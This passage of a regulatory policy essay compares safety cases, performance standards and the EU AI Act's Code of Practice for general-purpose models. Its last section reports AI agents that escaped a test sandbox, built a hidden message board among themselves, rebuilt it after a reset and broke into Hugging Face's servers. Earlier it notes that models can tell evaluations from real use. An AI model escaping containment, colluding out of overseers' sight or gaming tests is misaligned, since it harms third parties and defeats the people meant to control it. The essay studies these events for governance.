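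That number is surprisingly large, roughly four times the yearly average for reported juice outbreaks. Vojdani (2008) reviewed the outbreaks reported to the national surveillance system from 1995 to 2005 and found 21, which had caused 1,366 illnesses, or about 124 a year. "Juice-bearing products", the category in Minor and Parrett's study, may be wider than fruit juice, and their method also counts illnesses from any increase that the rule prevented. Outbreaks in Vojdani's data ranged from two cases to 398, so one large outbreak can account for most of a year's illnesses. The estimate is therefore better evidence that the rule reduced illnesses than of how many it prevented.

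It is also unclear how much the plans themselves contributed. According to Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations*, the FDA's scientific advisers had recommended hazard plans together with a "5-log reduction performance standard". The final rule included this standard, which required producers to cut the number of dangerous microbes by a factor of 100,000. Producers therefore had both a process obligation and a measurable target, and the study evaluates the two together.

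The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* gives the planning no credit: "The solution was not HACCP, it was pasteurization." This is probably too harsh, because although heating kills the microbes, a plan can help ensure that the equipment reaches the right temperature every day and that somebody notices when it does not. Still, the juice rule is better evidence for planning backed by a numerical standard than for planning alone.

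In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese describe the gains from flexible rules as "marginal and at times only potential" and ask whether those gains justify wider use of the rules.

### The Nimrod's safety case

Averages across thousands of plants are weak evidence about rare catastrophes, the kind of harm that worries Russell most. Regulators in aviation and offshore oil have often relied on safety cases, and Russell's burden of proof would require the same kind of argument.

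On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

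The people preparing the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. Haddon-Cave found that the work had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified. The ministry's project team did not supervise the work properly, and QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, let it through. A regulator who checked only that the safety case existed would have found it in order.

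Nancy Leveson thinks the format itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warns that, because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook or explain away the rest. She would have engineers start from the accident and look for ways the system could cause it. A chatbot developer asked to show that its safeguards work can present 5,000 refusals, but if asked how a teenager could get round them, it has to look for the wording that succeeds.

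### The defence from offshore oil

In July 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Until then, Britain had relied largely on detailed rules and inspections. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the disaster, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case, because complying with detailed rules had not made operators think systematically about major accidents. In the safety case, the operator now has to describe how the installation works, how it will prevent blowouts, what risks the pipelines pose and what workers should do in an emergency. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, has to approve it.

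Defenders of safety cases consider that last step essential. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argues in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012) that the system needs a competent, independent regulator and workers who take part. On this view, the Nimrod case shows what happens when nobody outside the project seriously challenges the argument. Haddon-Cave also wanted to keep safety cases, but proposed making them shorter, writing them in-house and calling them "risk cases".

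Other countries scrutinise operators' safety plans differently. Norwegian operators write their plans with input from trade unions and the regulator but do not need approval. The three sides usually settle problems without sanctions. The United States made safety management plans compulsory offshore after the Deepwater Horizon explosion of 2010. It also added independent auditors and gave every employee the power to stop work in a dangerous situation.

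The defence is plausible, but the accident record can provide little evidence for it. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* judged it too early to compare how well these systems manage the risks of offshore drilling. Major accidents are also too rare to settle the question quickly. If a disaster like Piper Alpha would happen on average once in 30 years under the old rules, there would be a 37 per cent chance of none in the next 30 years even if safety cases had made no difference. AI regulators will face the same problem with catastrophic risks, so a few years without a catastrophe after a new law will be weak evidence that it works.

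### Measurable limits and how firms met them

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known case of a measurable standard failing. US rules limited them to 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, and the cars met the limit in the official laboratory test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University measured the emissions of two of the models on ordinary roads. One emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times.

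Volkswagen's software used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect the laboratory test, and ran the full emission controls only then. In September 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had software of this kind. Cary Coglianese and Jennifer Nash, in *The Law of the Test* (2017), argue that the problem went beyond one dishonest firm. In the 1990s, makers of lorry engines had sold engines that performed well in the official test but polluted more on the motorway. Manufacturers can design for the test when they know it in advance and it covers only part of normal driving.

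A standard can also fail without any deception. American fuel economy rules required car makers to raise the average for new cars from 18 to 27.5 miles per gallon by 1985, with a fine of $55 per vehicle for each mile per gallon of shortfall. A company that sold a million cars and missed the target by two miles per gallon would have owed $110 million. Fuel economy followed the standards closely. But light trucks had a lower target, so manufacturers redesigned large cars to count as trucks, which helped create the market for sport utility vehicles. Once the target stopped rising, manufacturers used engineering improvements to increase power and acceleration rather than fuel economy.

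New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with standards for how buildings should perform. The standards described the right result, but nobody could tell in time whether a building met them. Builders tried cheaper new materials, and neither they nor the regulators had enough experience to know whether the materials would keep water out. The materials let water in, and several thousand buildings were later found to be at risk of collapse.

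Measurement worked much better for sulphur dioxide from American power stations. A 1990 law aimed to cut emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level. It gave large power stations tradable allowances and required each to hold enough to cover its emissions. Like a performance standard, the law let companies choose how to cut emissions, and some switched to coal with less sulphur. Every plant had to install equipment that measured its emissions continuously, so it could not comply by running cleanly only during tests. With stiff penalties, the programme achieved very high compliance.

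Two Dutch water pollution taxes show that results depend heavily on measurement. A tax on industrial discharges reduced pollution by more than 90 per cent, while one on farm manure achieved very little. *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* attributes the difference partly to better monitoring technology and the small number of industrial polluters, and partly to a more effective regulator.

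### Risk assessments by large online platforms

The closest digital precedent is the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 34 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks of their services at least once a year. The risks include illegal content, damage to elections and fundamental rights, and harm to children and mental health. Article 35 requires these companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks. Outside auditors check compliance every year, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

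The companies published their first reports in late 2024. Most listed risks, rated their likelihood and severity, described existing safeguards and judged how much risk remained. A group of civil society organisations coordinated by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe reviewed the reports in March 2025. It found that they mainly covered what users post and said too little about the platforms' own design, such as their recommendation systems. The companies also gave little data on whether their safeguards worked, for example whether tools to protect teenagers reduced the number who saw material about self-harm.

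In April 2024 the European Commission quickly opened proceedings against TikTok for failing to assess the risk of addiction before launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment not to bring them back in the EU.

Poor assessments have taken longer to deal with. In July 2025 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that the online marketplace Temu had relied on general industry information in its assessment instead of details of its own marketplace. The Commission also drew on a mystery shopping exercise, which found that customers were very likely to come across illegal products, including baby toys and small electronics. In effect, it used evidence about outcomes to show that the process was inadequate.

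The Commission made a similar preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026, over features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. It said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long children spent on the app at night. TikTok had the best access to that information, which is the usual argument for letting firms assess their own risks, but the Commission thought the company had failed to use it.

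Preliminary findings do not settle a case, because the company can reply before the Commission decides. The Commission had been enforcing the duty since August 2023, but up to that point it had not gone beyond preliminary findings in faulting the content of a risk assessment. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned advertising records, researchers' access to data and misleading verification badges. An investigation of X's chatbot Grok, opened in January 2026, also covers the company's risk assessment.

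### What carries over to AI developers

Stavins and Miller report a model in which planning duties are likely to cost less than other rules, for the same reduction in risk, when firms differ widely, when the risk is hard to measure, when ordinary rules would require the regulator to gather a lot of information, and when the extent of the risk is uncertain. All four conditions apply to general-purpose AI. *Management-Based Regulation*, an earlier study by Coglianese and Lazer of food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, also treats the approach as better suited to some conditions than others.

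In the same model, however, success depends on a strong link between planning effort and lower risk. That link is weaker for AI than it was for juice. A juice producer who found a hazard could usually pasteurise, and knew roughly how many microbes this would kill. An AI developer who finds that users can extract self-harm instructions can retrain its model and add filters, but has no fix with a known and lasting effect.

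| Condition for success | Evidence from other industries | Does it hold for AI developers? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm knows how to remove the danger once it finds it. | Juice producers could pasteurise. | For some risks. Users keep finding ways round safeguards. |
| The firm benefits from acting on its plan. | Plants with cheap ways to cut pollution used them. | Sometimes. Many safeguards cost money or customers. |
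| A capable outsider challenges the plan. | British offshore operators need approval; nobody effectively challenged the Nimrod's safety case. | Only if regulators or auditors have the staff and the access. |
| The regulator can measure the harm or something close to it. | Monitors recorded sulphur dioxide, but New Zealand's regulators could not tell which buildings would leak. | For a few well-defined behaviours. |
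| Measurement covers normal use. | Power stations had continuous monitoring; Volkswagen's cars faced a known laboratory test. | Rarely so far, though it is possible for models that developers run themselves. |

The conditions in the last two rows matter most for behavioural rules. A pre-release test of an AI model resembles Volkswagen's laboratory test, and the model may behave differently when tested than in real use, even if no engineer intended to cheat. Joe Needham and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could often distinguish tests from real use, though not as well as people could.

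Continuous measurement would be harder to game. When a developer runs a chatbot on its own servers, every answer passes through them, so an auditor could in principle check a random sample for a specified failure, such as giving self-harm instructions. Users' conversations would need protection, and someone would have to decide which answers counted as failures. The method would not work for models that anyone can download and run, because their developers never see most of the answers.

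## What the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice require

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models almost entirely through process obligations. Even these obligations are uncommon elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) examined 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that have no leading AI developer of their own. It found that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

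### Duties for all models and for the most advanced

Article 53 applies to every provider, which in EU law is the company that develops a model and places it on the market. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. A provider must:

- write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request
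- give information about the model to companies that want to build it into their own products
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content it trained the model on

A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its parameters does not have to write the technical documentation or inform other companies, unless the model poses a systemic risk. None of the four duties depends on how the model behaves, so a provider whose chatbot insults customers could still fulfil them all.

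Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers). Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about twelve days to do that many. The Commission can also classify a model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Georgetown University's research centre CSET (2025) lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models that Article 55 covers.

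Providers of these models must evaluate them using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. They must also protect the models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The duty to mitigate risks is the part of Article 55 that comes closest to governing the model's behaviour, because a provider can hardly reduce a risk without changing what the model does or who can use it. But the article sets no maximum level of risk. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives examples of how to meet the duty. They include risk-management policies and monitoring after release (in the version on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya), which are also steps for the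 company to take.

### What a signature is worth

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the Act's obligations in more detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people took part. The chapters on transparency and copyright concern Article 53, and the Safety and Security chapter concerns Article 55. Signing is voluntary. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act.

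Under Article 55 of the Act, providers "may rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard, a technical standard with special status in EU law, is published. Only the harmonised standard brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company that follows it complies with the Act. On that wording, the AI Office could still find that a signatory had failed to mitigate a systemic risk despite following every measure in the Code. CSET and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) both write that following the Code brings the presumption, which differs from the Act's text.

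Signing the Code still makes a large practical difference. The European Commission says in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations", but that its enforcement will focus on whether signatories adhere to the Code. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. Such a company would probably find the Code hard to ignore, since the Commission has already accepted the Code's methods as adequate and would have to assess the alternative from scratch.

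The Act as first adopted let the Commission give a code of practice "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission still describes the Code of Practice as voluntary in its questions and answers, last updated in July 2026.

The Act's duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

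### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Euronews (2025) reported about 26 in the first group of signatories, so the Commission's list may be incomplete or some companies may have left.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe is "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories, and the Commission's list still does not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

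All these companies must comply with the Act if they place models on the EU market. Article 55 therefore still applies to Meta for any model with systemic risk, but because Meta refused to sign the Code, it has no agreed account of what that article requires.

### From the framework to the model report

The Safety and Security chapter has ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, reproduces them in full on its web page *Safety & Security Chapter*.

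A company that signs the Code begins by writing a safety framework, which describes how it will assess and limit systemic risks. The framework must contain the company's criteria for accepting a risk, the safeguards required at each level of capability, and estimates of when its models will reach the next level. It must also state whether anyone outside the company, such as a government, influences the decision to release a model. The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, and send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. After release, the company must review the framework at least once a year.

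Next, the company identifies the systemic risks of its model. It must always include four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model helps someone cause an attack or accident involving such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
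- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

A provider must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These might include the risk that a chatbot gives self-harm instructions, since providers have to consider public mental health when they draw up their list. But a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a much weaker chatbot can recite lethal doses. A provider could reasonably conclude that the Code does not require it to assess this risk.

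The company then writes scenarios for each risk and gathers evidence from tests, published research, expert interviews and the model's use after release. When testing for misuse, it has to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the company searches for qualified ones and finds none, or the model is no riskier than a comparable one that the company can treat as safe. Finally, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm. It can express the estimate in figures or as a label such as "moderate" or "critical".

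The company uses these estimates to decide whether the risks are acceptable under its own criteria. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Safeguards can include filtering what users type and what the model answers, training the model to refuse certain requests, and at first giving access only to vetted users.

By the time the model goes on the market, the company must normally send the AI Office a model report. The report explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. It also includes the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. The company generally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

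The public sees much less, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and its reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. An independent researcher who wants to know why a company released a model might find only a summary or nothing at all.

The remaining commitments require the company to allocate responsibility for systemic risk among its managers and staff, report serious incidents by deadlines that depend on the harm, and keep records.

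### The passages closest to behavioural rules

Measure 4.1 has most of the parts of a performance standard, but in a true performance standard the regulator, rather than the provider, would set the threshold. For each of the four compulsory risks, the provider must define measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must describe and justify how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for flawed tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users get around.

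The tiers also measure capability rather than behaviour. A test for cyber offence shows what a model can do when skilled people try to get the most out of it, but a model in the highest tier might still refuse every criminal who asks for help. A provider may, but need not, include the model's tendencies in its definition of a tier.

CSET considers it critical that providers set their criteria in advance, because they cannot then adjust their tolerance just before a release. This is somewhat optimistic, since Measure 1.3 allows a provider to update its framework if it records what it changed and why, and does not expressly rule out a higher threshold. The AI Office would at least receive the new version and could ask why the provider changed the threshold.

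Measure 4.2 prohibits a provider from proceeding with developing, releasing or using a model unless it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Without that determination, the provider must take steps such as withholding or recalling the model, adding safeguards and assessing it again. The measure also applies to use inside the company before any customer has access. A company that released a model it had judged too dangerous would break its commitment, but a company with lax criteria will rarely reach that judgement.

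Measure 7.1 requires the model report to include a model specification, which describes how the provider intends the model to behave. The specification must give the principles the model should follow, their order of priority, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions the model receives before any user input. The provider chooses all of this content. If a provider specifies that its model refuses to write malicious software and the model writes some, the provider has not necessarily breached Measure 7.1, because it accurately reported its intention. The AI Office might still use the discrepancy as evidence that the safeguards are weak.

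Appendix 1.3 comes closest to naming forbidden conduct. Its list of model propensities, or behavioural tendencies, includes discriminatory bias, "colluding" with other AI systems and "lawlessness". It defines lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties of a person in a similar situation, or to other people's legally protected interests. This is close to what O'Keefe and his co-authors want developers to prevent when they argue for law-following AI. But the appendix lists these propensities as possible sources of systemic risk for providers to consider when they identify risks. A provider that found its model inclined to break the law would have to take this into account, but could still release the model if it judged the resulting risks acceptable.

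Measure 5.1 of the Code requires the safeguards themselves to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example against jailbreaking. An official could test this directly by trying to get past the safeguards, whatever the company's files contained. The safeguards must be robust enough to keep risk at an acceptable level, but the provider's own criteria largely determine that level.

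The rules against theft of the model are much more precise. Providers must encrypt the model's parameters with at least 256-bit security whenever they transport them, and check every six months who has access to them. Their defences must withstand at least a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers with up to €1 million and several months to spend. A company can depart from a listed security measure only if its alternative achieves the same objective. This fits Schuett and colleagues' view that rules on security can be more specific than rules on evaluation.

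### Two providers with the same test result

An invented case illustrates how much freedom Measure 4.1 leaves. Two companies, Alder and Birch, have developed equally capable models and are assessing them for cyber offence. Each lets its model try to break into 40 simulated company networks without human help, and each model takes over 12 of them, or 30 per cent. Both companies follow every step in the Code, including outside evaluation. Both companies' frameworks allow a model that reaches the next tier to be released only to vetted customers, and neither company has begun vetting.

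| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of networks at which the next tier begins | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Safety margin | 10 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Result plus margin | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Reason for the tier | A model this capable would let people with no hacking skills attack poorly defended targets, such as small hospitals. | Experienced criminals already take over half the test networks with existing tools, so a weaker model adds little to the danger. |
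| Decision | The model has reached the tier, so Alder withholds it until it can vet customers. | The model has not reached the tier, so Birch releases it to the public with ordinary filters. |

Alder breaks no rule by being cautious. The Code sets no maximum score, so the AI Office would have to rely on the Code's broader terms if it thought Birch should not have released its model.

The first is "appropriate". Risk tiers must be appropriate, which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Code's description of cyber offence includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" as well as making attacks more damaging. Birch compared its model only with experienced criminals, so its reasoning does not address someone who could not previously have broken into any network but might now be able to break into 30 per cent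 of them. The AI Office could therefore call the tier inappropriate without deciding where it should be, which seems to be its best argument.

The Code's references to good practice give the AI Office less help. The glossary defines best practice as whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as best at a given time. If most of them set the tier at half the networks, as Birch did, Alder would look unusual. "State of the art" is more demanding than best practice, because it means the forefront of research, governance and technology. Birch's tests, its risk estimates and its framework as a whole must meet that standard. The AI Office could object if Birch had used an outdated test, but it would find it harder to show that the state of the art required a tier of 25 per cent.

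Research on AI risk has not settled the question either. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that established risk management standards usually rest on explicit methods for determining how much risk is tolerable, whereas AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. European transport regulation, for example, applies the principle that a new system may introduce no more risk than existing ones. Birch might claim to follow a similar principle, since it compared its model with tools that criminals already have. The Code neither adopts nor excludes that principle.

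The duty to justify is more promising. Birch must justify how its tiers ensure that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Merely asserting that they do would not be enough, because "ensure" is a strong word. If a court followed the approach of the Bulgarian data-breach case, Birch would have to prove that its measures were appropriate, and the court would examine their substance. At least one company might struggle to prove this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework zero for the process behind its risk tolerance. It found no sign that the company had consulted the public or regulators about acceptable risk, or considered whether its tolerance departed from norms in other industries.

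Birch's ten-point safety margin can also be challenged on statistical grounds. In a test of only 40 networks, a result of 30 per cent is consistent with a true rate of about 18 to 45 per cent. Ten points do not fully cover this variation, and the margin must also allow for attackers who may get more out of the model than the testers did. A margin of 20 points would be easier to defend, and it would put the model at 50 per cent, Birch's threshold.

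Birch could answer both objections by running the test on several hundred networks, which would reduce the uncertainty, and paying for a study of whether beginners attack more successfully with the model than without it. If the study found only a small effect and Birch still set its tier at 50 per cent, the AI Office's only remaining argument would be that the level of risk was too high, and little in the Code supports that argument.

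Under Article 93 of the Act, the Commission can request mitigation measures if its own evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, even if the provider has followed every step in the Code. But the meaning of "systemic risk" is open to dispute. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) argues that the Act turns uncertainty about the term into a flexible legal category without resolving it. Christoph Winter, who edits a legal commentary on these provisions, says that many of the most important ones have more than one reasonable interpretation (Institute for Law & AI, *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law*, 2026).

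Meanwhile, Birch's model is on sale and Alder's is not, so Alder has a commercial reason to raise its tier the next time it updates its framework. If it does, both companies will have a threshold of 50 per cent, which will then be closer to counting as best practice.

### Who decides inside the company

Suppose Birch's head of product chose the threshold of 50 per cent, and her bonus depends on how quickly the company releases models. Commitment 8 tries to prevent this kind of conflict of interest. Measure 8.1 requires a provider to allocate four responsibilities:

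- overseeing the management of systemic risk
- owning the risk, which means managing it from day to day and dealing with serious incidents
- supporting and monitoring the people who manage it
- giving the board, or a similar independent body, assurance that the system works

The Code describes one arrangement that is presumed to be sufficient. A committee of the board oversees risk. Senior executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing it. At least one executive who is not in charge of research or products supports and monitors their work. An internal audit function or similar body checks the arrangements. Birch could organise itself differently, but it would have to show that its structure clearly allocated all four responsibilities.

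Measures 8.2 and 8.3 are looser and require appropriate resources for the people responsible and a "healthy risk culture", shown by, for example, staff who feel comfortable raising concerns and managers who do not punish them for it. An anonymous staff survey can give some evidence of this culture, but a company under commercial pressure could score well and still choose a lenient threshold.

*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a European Commission report published on 28 October 2026, discusses how to interpret Commitment 8. It examines the commitment's wording, legal context and purpose, taking account of proportionality and the principle that EU law should have practical effect. It also compares the Code with best practices in other safety-critical industries. Based on this analysis, it sets out priorities for providers and a detailed checklist for Measure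 8.1, which it describes as the part of the commitment most in need of clarification.

Measure 8.1 is already one of the more detailed parts of the Code. If companies need a legal analysis and a checklist to know who should be responsible for risk, they presumably need at least as much help with Measure 4.1, where only the word "appropriate" governs how high a tier may be. Guidance on Measure 4.1 would do more to resolve the dispute with Birch than guidance on Measure 8.1. Signatories have already agreed to interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance, so guidance that a tier for cyber offence must take account of unskilled attackers would have considerable influence.

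### What the drafters thought was missing

The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter published a statement alongside the final text in July 2025. They called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but warned that it was "only a part of a wider regulatory regime" and listed what else the Commission needed to do.

They were concerned that the rules would cover too many companies. They had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggested raising the threshold, adding criteria based on capability, and giving providers a quick way to contest the presumption. More providers would mean more reports for officials to read. Ten providers with one leading model each would send the AI Office about 20 updated reports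 a year, while a hundred would send about 200, leaving officials less time to find weaknesses like those in Birch's safety margin.

The drafters also wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and emergency updates in exceptional cases. The European Commission has since said it will review the Code at least every two years. AI develops so quickly that a threshold that seemed cautious at one review could be badly out of date by the next, so the drafters asked the AI Office to issue guidance continuously between reviews.

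They recommended a dedicated channel for employees to report concerns anonymously, with the same rights as whistleblowers who report to national authorities. A model report might not show that Birch chose its threshold after seeing the test results, but someone who attended the meeting could tell the AI Office.

Their most urgent request was for more staff. They endorsed a proposal to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They also wanted the Commission to recruit more like the UK's AI Security Institute, which approaches leading researchers directly, hires them quickly and pays them well above usual government rates, even though it has no regulation to enforce. Without such changes, they expected much of the best talent to go to other institutes.

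Finally, they asked for a technical foresight unit, because the AI Office's staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier. Officials need this knowledge to apply the Code's standards. An official who does not know which new techniques make models better at hacking cannot tell whether a provider's tests are state of the art, or whether its safety margin allows for what attackers will be able to do next month.

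## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach and the first EU enforcement

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers, three weeks before the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. The accident involved both cyber offence and loss of control, two of the four risks that the Code makes every signatory assess. It also raised a difficult legal question, because OpenAI had not yet released one of the two models the agents ran on.

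### An accident during a safety test

The other company was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face detected the attack, reported it to law enforcement and made it public on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 20 July OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. It admitted this publicly the next day, in a statement covered by Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

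OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could attack computer systems. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems, apparently without any human telling them to.

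HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the agents fixated on the test and inferred that Hugging Face probably held the solutions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, differed slightly in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, rather than steal the answers. METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

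OpenAI had discovered the message board before the Hugging Face breach, according to a talk that two of its employees gave at a security conference on 5 August, which Anselm Küsters summarises in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*. The company reset the board and closed the weaknesses that made it possible. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the sharing that followed eventually led to the breach.

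Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its Claude models, like OpenAI's, had entered other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet, and Claude got in through weak passwords or access points with no password.

### Whether the Act covers a test

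OpenAI was arguably carrying out a process obligation when the accident happened. Under the Code, testers should elicit as much capability from a model as an attacker could. That is a good reason to switch off the filters, but doing so also made the test more dangerous. Since a required test can itself create a hazard, a thorough risk assessment would have to cover the test. The AI Office can check whether OpenAI's assessment did, because signatories have to send it their safety frameworks unredacted.

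The AI Office must show that the Act applies before it can use the answer against OpenAI. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Küsters thinks this exemption probably puts the breach outside the reporting duty, because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release, when the exemption applies.

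GPT-5.6 Sol, however, was already on sale in Europe, as Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out, so a test of that model took place after its release. OpenAI has said that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, and would presumably answer that this model did most of the damage. The Act does not specify what happens when a released and an unreleased model act together.

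The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) describes a debate among lawmakers and legal experts over whether an escape counts as such testing. OpenAI had not planned a real-world test, but its agents attacked real servers. Hardwareluxx reports that, according to a Commission official, the Act can apply if a model breaks out of a test and affects the EU market. Article 55 also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development, as well as from its release and use, which would make little sense if the Act covered nothing before release.

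Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that OpenAI's breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. That seems right, because the AI Office's argument is decent this time but depends on the involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. The argument would be much weaker if only an unreleased model had been involved, and Arnold and Llerena expect developers' internal models to be mostly more capable than the public ones, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

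On paper, the Code reaches further than the Act because it also covers development and internal use. But if the Act does not apply to a test, the Commission has no legal duty to take enforcement action, regardless of what OpenAI has signed. Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how companies should report accidents during testing, whether through the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine crashes on both test and commercial flights.

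### Which incidents a company has to report

Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. Almost everything depends on what "serious" means. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome, and there are four:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
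- a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The incident or malfunction may lead to the outcome directly or indirectly, according to Taylor Wessing's (2025) article on the Commission's draft guidance for high-risk AI systems. But an agent that enters a stranger's server, looks around and leaves may have caused none of the four outcomes in the definition. The definition works better for a medical device that injures a patient than for an event that matters mainly as a warning.

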